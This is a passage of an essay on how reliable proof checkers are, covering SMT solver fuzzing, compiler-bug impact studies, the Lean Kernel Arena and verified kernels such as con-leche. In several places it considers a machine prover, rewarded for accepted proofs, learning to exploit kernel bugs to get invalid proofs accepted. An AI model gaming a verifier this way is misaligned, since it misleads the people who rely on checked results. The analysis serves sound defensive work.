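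YinYang also found an unsatisfiable formula about strings that both solvers declared satisfiable. Comparing the solvers' answers would have missed this error. Csmith's developers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, but a solver can give only two definite answers, so two wrong solvers will agree.

A second tool, OpFuzz, is simpler still. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, describe how it takes an existing formula and swaps one operator for another that accepts the same kind of data. One of their examples takes two swaps:

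1. The original formula is 2*a*/*a* > *a* × *a* > 1.
2. Replacing "greater than" with "equals" gives 2*a*/*a* = *a* × *a* = 1.
3. Replacing the second multiplication with division gives 2*a*/*a* = *a*/*a* = 1.

If *a* is not zero, the last formula is false, because 2*a*/*a* is 2. But the solvers' standard lets division by zero have any value. When *a* = 0, both fractions are 0/0, which can be 1, so the formula has a solution. Z3 wrongly returned "unsat", meaning no solution exists. Lean's remainder bug of 2021 also involved division by zero, and in both cases a short, ordinary-looking input triggered the error.

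OpFuzz started mostly from benchmark formulas that the solvers' developers had long used in competitions. These formulas very rarely triggered a bug when left unmodified. The table compares the soundness bugs that OpFuzz and two other tools found with those found in other ways. The first row gives the totals from the solvers' public bug trackers, minus the bugs that YinYang found.

| Source | Period | Z3 | CVC4 or cvc5 |
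|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except YinYang | Z3: 4.5 years to October 2019; CVC4: 9 years | 122 | about 37 |
| YinYang | Four months of 2019 | 24 | 5 |
| OpFuzz | One year to September 2020 | 157 | 27 |
| Once4All | Reported in 2025 | 3 | 1 |

OpFuzz found soundness bugs in Z3 about six times as fast as all other sources combined had, and in CVC4 about seven times as fast. These are rates per year, so they have the same weakness as the comparisons of AI bug hunts with ordinary use of a kernel. But they do show that a solver with a good reputation can contain many bugs that its users have not encountered. The problem was not limited to Z3 and CVC4. In *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020) reported 29 critical bugs across seven mature solvers.

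According to Winterer's *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (2024), five years of this work produced 483 reports of soundness bugs in the two solvers, and developers had fixed 349 of them. Tests with another tool suggested that recent versions are more often correct.

More recently, *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) used GPT-4 to write small programs that generate pieces of formulas, based on the solvers' documentation. Testing the solvers on about ten million formulas led to 45 bug reports, four of them for soundness bugs. Most of the bugs were recent and affected only development versions, but three in Z3 were more than six years old. Earlier fuzzers could not have found eleven of the bugs, because they involved features that were new or specific to a single solver. One bug occurred only if the formula contained a quantifier ("there exists a number *f*") unrelated to the rest of the formula.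 A search that leaves useless steps in its output might produce such a formula, but a human author would have no reason to write one.

People have also found soundness bugs without fuzzing. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one that the company's engineers found while testing a verifier for cryptographic programs. The verifier had translated an ordinary program into a formula, and cvc5 wrongly answered "unsat". The engineers reduced the problem to the equation 2*v* + *w* = 4, which has the solution *v* = 2, *w* = 0. The equation would have no solution if *v* and *w* were bits, each 0 or 1, because the left side would be at most 3, but the formula did not restrict them to bits. The solver applied its rule for bits before checking that the variables were bits. The fix, added to cvc5 in February 2026, moved six lines of code.

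In this case, a non-adversarial program sent a formula to a checker and got a false "proof" back. Nobody has yet reported this for a proof kernel, but it is fairly typical of solvers. Before 2019, nearly all known soundness bugs in Z3 and CVC4 were found through applications that used these solvers and generated their formulas automatically. The fuzzing results therefore compare familiar machine input with unfamiliar machine input, rather than machine input with human input. This suggests that what matters is a change in the input distribution, not whether a human or a machine wrote the input.

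### How often such bugs affect real software

Compiler developers have long argued about whether bugs found with random programs are worth fixing. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang et al., 2019) measured how such bugs affect real software. Its results are the best evidence against concluding too much from the discovery of these bugs.

They took 45 bugs in the LLVM compiler that developers had already fixed. Csmith and three other families of fuzzers had found 27 of them, users compiling their own code had reported 10, and the other 8 came from Alive, a tool for formally verifying parts of the compiler. They then compiled 309 software packages from the Debian operating system, about 10 million lines of code in all, in three stages for each bug:

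1. They added warnings to the repaired compiler that showed when it reached the code that had contained the bug, and when the conditions for the bug seemed to hold.
2. They compiled each package with the compiler versions from just before and just after the repair, and compared the resulting machine code function by function.
3. If the machine code differed, they ran the package's own tests on both versions. They also examined some of the differences by hand, looking for inputs that would make the two versions behave differently.

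The percentages in the table are shares of successful builds, where a build is one package compiled for one bug.

| | Fuzzers | Users | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 27 | 10 | 8 |
| Builds that reached the faulty code | 70% | 65% | 43% |
| Builds where the bug may have been triggered | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| Builds with different machine code | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| Bugs that changed any package | 12 | 2 | 2 |
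| Differences in test results | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Compiling real software often reached the faulty compiler code, but this rarely had a visible effect. Of 8,284 builds for the fuzzers' bugs, 477 had different machine code, and tests revealed a changed result in only one, the command-line shell zsh. The differences usually affected a tiny fraction of a package's functions. For one of Csmith's bugs, the researchers studied all 52 affected functions and concluded that none could fail when run.

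Package tests can miss failures. In the 39 packages where the researchers could measure coverage, the median test suite ran 47% of the code, and about 13% of the test runs could not go ahead. As a check, they repeated the experiment with the database SQLite, whose tests cover over 98% of its code. The only failure was in the code that runs the tests. The sample probably overstates how harmful the average compiler bug is, because it excludes bugs that need unusual compiler settings.

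The bugs that users had reported did no more damage than the fuzzers' bugs. This surprised Marcozzi and colleagues, since the users' bugs had already affected at least one real program. The comparison is rough, because two of the 27 fuzzer-found bugs account for 329 of the 477 changed builds. Without those two, the share of builds changed by fuzzer-found bugs would be about 2%, the same as for users' bugs. The researchers suggest that developers of a mature compiler have already fixed the bugs that common code triggers, so the remaining bugs are corner cases, whoever finds them. One would expect this from Adams's figures on IBM software.

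Applied to proof checkers, these results suggest that the kernel bugs from the summer of 2026 would hardly ever affect proofs like those in Mathlib, or the similar proof terms produced by provers that imitate people. But an author who is looking for a weakness might still exploit such a bug. One of the 27 fuzzer-found compiler bugs, number 15940, changed none of the 307 packages that compiled, yet other researchers had used it to build a demonstration backdoor, a program whose source looks innocent but whose compiled version lets an attacker in.

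The study also applies less directly to provers that search widely, whose inputs may not resemble ordinary work. Compiler developers marked at least eight later reports from application programmers as duplicates of wrong-code bugs that Csmith had found. This shows that some of the bugs did affect real work, though eight is few compared with the 281 bugs reported in GCC and LLVM.

### Fuzzing a program verified in Lean

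*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how Kiran Gopinathan fuzzed a compression program called lean-zip in April 2026. Ten AI agents had written the program in Lean and proved, among other things, that any data under a gigabyte can be compressed and then decompressed to give back the original. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the code's verified status would not lead Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, to give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105 million runs.

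It found two bugs, both outside the verified code. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime requested 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* was 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and read far more data into them, overwriting the memory that followed.

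The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the proofs than 105 million runs might suggest. The fuzzers were mainly looking for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design already prevents most memory errors, even in programs without proofs. CompCert is the better test of what proofs achieve because Csmith was checking for wrong results, which CompCert's proofs rule out.

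The runtime bug matters more for proof checking because Lean's kernel depends on the same runtime. The reference-counting bug that OpenAI's models found later that year was also an integer overflow, but that one did lead to a proof of `False`. In years of writing Lean proofs, people had not needed an array of 2^64 − 1 bytes or four billion references to one object.

### What carries over to proof kernels

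Z3 has over 436,000 lines of code and CVC4 over 238,000. In a year, OpFuzz found one soundness bug for every 2,800 lines of Z3 and one for every 8,800 lines of CVC4. At those rates, a hypothetical kernel of 10,000 lines would have between one and four. This estimate is crude because a kernel applies fixed rules and needs few of the clever shortcuts that make solvers fast. Still, it suggests that the solvers' hundreds of bugs reflect their size as well as their quality, and that a kernel should have far fewer, though not necessarily none. The eight bugs found in Lean in the summer of 2026 fit that reasonably well.

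A kernel also handles large inputs differently from a compiler. Csmith found the most distinct crashes per day with programs averaging 81 kilobytes, and its developers think one reason is that features interact more in a large program. A kernel checks one declaration at a time, so a proof of 13 million lines is more like many small inputs than one large one. A single enormous proof term, such as some tactics generate, would be closer to Csmith's large programs.

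Marcozzi's reassuring figures for compilers are harder to apply to kernels, because a kernel only accepts or rejects. A compiler fault matters only if it changes the machine code, the changed code runs, and the difference affects the result. Most faults fail at least one of these conditions. If a kernel wrongly accepts a declaration, the error is in the library immediately. A malformed declaration often proves nothing false by itself, as with Lean's nested-type bug, but there are fewer stages at which a kernel error can turn out to be harmless.

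Programmers whose code misbehaves will rewrite it until it works, even if the compiler is at fault, as Firefox's developers did to work around an LLVM bug. Ordinary software therefore becomes less likely to trigger compiler bugs. A random generator like Csmith does not adjust its programs in either direction. A prover rewarded for accepted proofs can become more likely to trigger a checker's bugs, so neither Debian's packages nor Csmith's programs are a good model for it.

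The closest match may be BanditFuzz, a fuzzer for SMT solvers that uses reinforcement learning. Its developers were mainly interested in formulas that make solvers slow, but Winterer and colleagues report that it also produced 1,600 different formulas on which four solvers gave inconsistent results. Its developers did not work out how many separate bugs were responsible, so a few bugs could account for all 1,600. Similarly, a prover that had learned one way to get invalid proofs past a kernel would produce many proofs that exploit the same error.

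## Checks that rely less on a record of past use

A checker's clean record is evidence of a low rate of false acceptances only for proofs from the same source as those in the record. Shrinking the set of invalid proofs that the checker accepts helps with every source, including future provers. Users can shrink this set by running a second checker, and developers can shrink it by proving the kernel correct or making it refuse unusual input.

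### What a second checker is worth

If two equally reliable checkers fail independently, their false-acceptance rates multiply, which would almost cancel the selection effect of long searches. In the earlier example of a very hard problem, with one false acceptance per million attempts, 91% of the accepted proofs were invalid. How much a second checker would lower that share depends on how often it accepts the same invalid proofs as the first.

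| False acceptances that the second checker repeats | Invalid share of the proofs that both accept |
|---|---|
| All | 91% |
| 1 in 8 | 56% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in a million (independent failures) | 0.001% |

To bring the invalid share below 1%, the second checker must repeat fewer than about one in a thousand.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence system. Most of the programs were very reliable. But in tests on a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. Different programmers had mishandled the same difficult geometric cases.

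Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains why separate authors are not enough. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*. The average failure rate *q* is the mean of *θ*(*x*) over the inputs. Two separately written programs both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², and the mean of that is

*q*² + Var(*θ*).

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one input in a thousand is hard, that a new checker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on it, and that no checker fails on the others. Then *q* is one in a million, but two checkers fail together on one input in a billion, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

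If a machine prover sends hard inputs a hundred times as often as people do, false acceptances become a hundred times as frequent, whether a proof must pass one checker or both. Requiring the second checker still makes false acceptances a thousand times rarer, but it does not reduce the hundredfold increase caused by the change in source.

The Lean bugs from the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of how often two kernels share a weakness. An up-to-date copy of nanoda, running on exported proofs, would have stopped the known exploits of seven of the eight confirmed soundness bugs. It accepted the bogus proof for the eighth, a bug in the test for propositions. One in eight is far more than one in a million, although with so few bugs the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 53%. It is also a proportion of bugs, which may differ a lot from the proportion of false acceptances in ordinary work. People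 found these bugs by attacking the official kernel, and someone looking for weaknesses that both kernels share might have found more of them.

Lean4lean had copied the nested-type bug along with the official kernel's code, so as a second opinion on that bug it was worth nothing.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena compares many checkers on the same input. It listed five checkers in February 2026 and 36 by early December. They now run on 150 valid proofs and 30 corner cases with no required answer, as well as the 97 invalid proofs. A checker may accept, reject or decline a test, and a crash or timeout counts as declining. The arena ranks checkers by fewest wrong acceptances, then fewest wrong rejections, then speed.

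| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Wrongly accepted | Declined | Valid proofs accepted | Wrongly rejected | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel (C++) | 97 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| nanoda (Rust) | 97 | 0 | 0 | 148 | 0 | 2 |
| lean4lean (Lean) | 97 | 0 | 0 | 143 | 7 | 0 |
| con-leche (Lean) | 94 | 0 | 3 | 144 | 0 | 6 |
| evmlean (Solidity) | 86 | 0 | 11 | 106 | 0 | 44 |
| vow-lean-kernel (Vow) | 84 | 2 | 11 | 116 | 1 | 33 |

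Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof, making 29 errors in total. If these errors were spread randomly over the 97 tests, most tests would produce no errors and a few would produce one or two. But six checkers fail the same test, which covers the computation rules of nested types. The six include two pairs whose names suggest a common origin, so there may be only four separate designs among them. Even so, the errors seem to cluster where the specification is hard, as Knight and Leveson found.

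Many of the 36 are related. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a fork of nanoda that skips comparing the types of proofs to save time. Other entries are versions of one checker in different languages. Even authors who share no code may have read the same guide, since *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by nanoda's author, is partly meant for people who want to write a checker. A mistake in it could appear in several checkers.

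Developers can also download the tests and correct their checkers until they pass, so a perfect score mostly shows that a checker lacks the known bugs. Even if the 97 invalid proofs were a random sample of all the bad input a checker might receive, a perfect score would only put the rate of wrong acceptances among such input below about 3%, by the three-over-*n* rule. The Arena's main contribution is to test whether checkers reject invalid proofs, which Mathlib hardly does.

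### What con-leche's proof covers

Joachim Breitner wanted a checker that did not depend on anyone having thought of the right test. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he calls the worry about sneaky provers theoretical, because he has seen no agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. However, there was a real spike in kernel bugs.

The initial plan, at the end of July, was a checker that justified each of its own steps. Breitner had Claude modify nanoda so that it also produced proofs in a small system for set theory. If [*e*] is the set that interprets a Lean expression *e*, the checker had to prove that [*e*] = [*e*′] whenever it simplified *e* to *e*′, and that [*e*] is an element of [*t*] whenever it found that *e* has type *t*. A bug in the checker would then have led to a missing justification instead of a false theorem. The program could handle a good part of Mathlib,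 but the extra work at every step made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

Con-leche needs only one proof, which covers the whole program. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. According to de Moura, the theorem is that every environment (a collection of declarations) con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each element of the type as an element of that set. `False` has no elements, so its set is empty. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the model would have to interpret that proof as an element of the empty set, which is impossible.

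The theorem covers every environment con-leche accepts, whether a student wrote it, a search found it or an attacker constructed it. It doesn't depend on probabilities, so it still holds when the distribution of inputs changes, a guarantee that no amount of error-free use can provide.

In November 2026 Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people rushed to check it with con-leche. They didn't need to know whether con-leche had been used on a similar proof before.

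The theorem doesn't establish that con-leche follows Lean's rules exactly or accepts every valid proof. In one of the Arena's corner cases, con-leche accepts a declaration that both the official kernel and nanoda reject. If the theorem holds, the declaration is harmless because it still has a model. Con-leche also declines six of the Arena's valid tests, including an 863 MB export called "cedar".

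### What the proof assumes

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency without further assumptions. Con-leche's proof therefore assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. The model follows work by Mario Carneiro, which used the standard axioms of set theory plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, sets so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that this theory and Lean's prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which is about whole numbers and sets of them. Someone who trusts Lean's logic on such statements is therefore relying on a theory of the same strength, so the consistency assumption is the least worrying one.

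A more awkward assumption is that the official Lean kernel was right to accept the proof that con-leche is sound. That proof is itself machine-written, and the kernel had needed repairs all summer. This would matter only if con-leche had a real flaw and the proof hid it by triggering a bug in the official kernel. Other kernels can recheck the proof. One of the Arena's valid tests is an export of the con-leche project, and nanoda and lean4lean both accept it. The export is 669 MB, so it probably includes the consistency proof.

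The theorem is also about con-leche's source code, which Lean's compiler turns into the program people run. That program uses Lean's runtime and its library for large numbers. The reference-counting bug that OpenAI's models found was in the runtime, so the proof would not have ruled it out.

Con-ron is meant to deal with this. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that Aeneas turns each Rust function into a Lean function that can succeed, crash or run forever. Aeneas leaves memory safety to the Rust compiler, so anyone using con-ron relies on Aeneas and that compiler instead of Lean's compiler and runtime.

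Because con-leche and con-ron use the same algorithm and rest on the same proof, each provides almost no independent check of the other's logic. Using both is still useful for detecting runtime faults, since a fault in Lean's runtime is unlikely to have a matching fault in Rust's. It is much easier to argue that these runtimes fail independently than that two kernels implementing the same difficult rules do.

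### Lean4lean and Candle

Carneiro's own verification project is older. His paper *Lean4Lean* presents a complete checker written in Lean, which is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, and reports progress towards proving the checker correct. In October 2026, de Moura expected the proof within a few months. By early December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

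Lean4lean follows the official C++ code closely, which is a drawback in a second checker but an advantage in a verified one, because a proof about lean4lean would also test the official kernel's design. If the design got a step wrong, the attempt to prove that step correct would fail. The proof would not cover mistakes found only in the C++ code. Lean4lean also wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's valid proofs, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which doesn't threaten soundness but would frustrate that proof's author.

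In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues described Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. Paulson calls it "the ultimate" choice for anyone worried about soundness. Candle runs on CakeML, a version of the language ML with a verified compiler, so its proof extends to the machine code. The theorem is that every fact the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof therefore covers the compiler and runtime, which con-leche's proof leaves out.

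Candle's proof also depends on HOL4, another proof assistant, having checked it correctly, on the processor behaving as its formal description says, and on a set theory strong enough to model the logic. Candle's task is easier than con-leche's, because higher-order logic has no universe levels and its kernel has no rules for nested types. Candle also cannot check Lean proofs, so it can't be used on the many machine proofs that now exist in Lean.

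Verified kernels also need maintenance. Lean's developers are simplifying its logic, and Breitner has to update con-leche and repair its proof for each change. The repaired proof then covers all inputs.

### Refusing unusual input

A kernel can also refuse proofs that rely on little-tested code. In the earlier invented example of a feature that is rare in Mathlib but common in a prover's output, up to 1% of the prover's proofs could be false acceptances. If the kernel refuses the feature, and the prover's other proofs resemble Mathlib's, that limit falls to about 1 in 100,000. But the kernel would also reject the proofs of the 30 Mathlib theorems that use the feature, and the prover would have to find other proofs for a tenth of its results.

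Real restrictions can be much less disruptive. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes a new rule for inductive types (#14582). A definition may have parameters, as the type of lists has a parameter for what the lists contain. The kernel now requires exactly the same parameters wherever the new type appears inside its own definition. The elaborator already enforced this, so the rule doesn't affect ordinary source, only metaprograms that send declarations straight to the kernel. Those had hardly any record of clean use before the change. Nanoda still accepts the Arena's corner case for this rule, while con-leche and the official kernel reject it.

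The limit on numbers (#14849) does affect ordinary source, though few people will reach it. Even the 41-million-digit prime that volunteers found in 2024, then the largest known, takes only 17 MB of the permitted 128 MB. Anyone who needs larger numbers can raise the limit with an environment variable. Whether Lean accepts a proof can then depend on a setting on the reader's computer, so an author who raises the limit ought to say so.

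Some of the Arena's checkers decline many more proofs than Con-leche, which declines six. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes one that declines any proof that exceeds its budget of time and memory. It makes no wrong decisions on the Arena's tests, but it declines 44 of the 150 valid proofs, including Mathlib.

A checker that refuses some input can still accept invalid proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes that program as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", because it declines any declaration it doesn't support, but the program accepts two invalid proofs. Restrictions also exclude one feature at a time, while most of the compiler bugs found with Csmith probably needed an unusual combination of features. A kernel cannot refuse every new combination of familiar features without refusing most new mathematics.

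One of the September changes checks the kernel's own output instead of restricting users. When the kernel generates the induction principle for a new type, it now also verifies that each computation rule gives a result of the right type (#14808). This check would have caught the missing induction hypothesis in the equality-cache bug, and according to the release notes, it rejects only declarations that were already malformed. Checks like this seem better than restrictions wherever developers can find them.

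### Proof terms or a smaller kernel

De Moura proposes using many kernels to guard against bugs in any one of them. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs the verified kernels, nanoda, lean4lean and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. This depends on proof terms, which anyone can export and recheck in a separate program. De Moura regards that separation as one of their main advantages.

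Paulson thinks proof terms are mostly a useless burden. Users store them so that a proof can be checked again if the first check goes wrong. In the Collatz case the second check went wrong too, and Paulson blames proof terms for the original failure, since systems that have them also tend to put complicated features into the kernel.

Large proofs produce large export files. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, and its export in the Arena takes up 5.9 GB. At the same ratio, the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would need about 31 GB, and a 50-million-line project about 118 GB. De Moura wants a more compact file format and external checkers that recheck only what has changed.

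Paulson would rather build the complicated features outside the kernel, from a few basic axioms. Isabelle turns an inductive definition into an operation on sets and proves that the operation has a smallest fixed point, which becomes the new type. For a recursive function, it finds a measure that shrinks with each call and proves that a function with the required equations exists. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, but a mistake in it leaves a proof unfinished, whereas the same mistake in a kernel rule could make `False` provable. A machine prover that tries hundreds of odd recursive definitions in Isabelle gets error messages for the bad ones, while the same search in Rocq tests the kernel's guard checker for such mistakes.

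Isabelle's history limits this argument. Kunčar and Popescu derived their contradiction from the rules for introducing constants and types, which users have to trust even in a minimal system. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had more bugs than HOL Light or HOL4.

Breitner has since shown that much of what Paulson asks for is possible in Lean. A by-product of the abandoned checker, called lean-inductive-models, constructs any inductive type from five basic ones and proves the computation rules as ordinary theorems. A checker in the Arena that appears to use this tool gives the right answer on every test. It needs 36 minutes of processor time for Mathlib, compared with about 34 for the official kernel. So keeping inductive types out of the kernel need not slow checking much, at least once somebody has done the hard work of constructing them from simpler types.

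Proof terms have also been useful since Paulson wrote. Because Lean exports them, people could recheck all of Mathlib, and later the Riemann proof, with a kernel that did not exist in July. Without proof terms, they would have had to rerun every proof script inside a new system.

### Human reading as the test

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reject the whole programme. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and they now apply this argument to OpenAI's October release. Anyone who relies on a Lean check must also trust the kernel, the compiler that built it and the operating system underneath. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that inspecting a program's source is not enough, because the compiler can be corrupt. A single false lemma in a shared library makes everything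 provable, so they expect a large number of unread proofs to hide a flaw that eventually spreads everywhere.

Their list of things to trust wrongly includes the language model's reasoning. If the kernel is correct, it doesn't matter how anybody found the proof. They also blame nanoda's failure in the Collatz case on blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but de Moura's postmortem describes two unrelated bugs. The regress is real, and con-leche doesn't end it, but it replaces a vague need for trust with a short list of assumptions that people can challenge one at a time. con-ron covers much of the compiler problem.

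Edsger Dijkstra answered an early version of the 1979 argument in an essay called "A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages". Xena's view that a Lean check is informative but not conclusive falls between the two sides.

Human reading also depends on a record of past use, and that record comes from proofs short enough to read. At five seconds a line, a person working eight hours a day would need about nine years to read the Fermat proof once. DeMillo and Lipton would say that an unreadable proof isn't functioning as a proof. That is a defensible view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the theorem is true. Their example of Euler's formula for polyhedra isn't very reassuring either, since by their account mathematicians needed another hundred years to find a definition that excluded the counterexamples.

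Human readers are still valuable as a second checker because their mistakes have little in common with a kernel's. A tired referee may miss a sign error that any kernel would catch, but would never accept a theorem because two hashes happened to match. DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI companies choose one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the floor. The audience could well discover that the definitions are wrong or that the central idea makes no sense. It would almost certainly miss a malformed declaration a few million lines into the code, so kernels still have to check for such errors.
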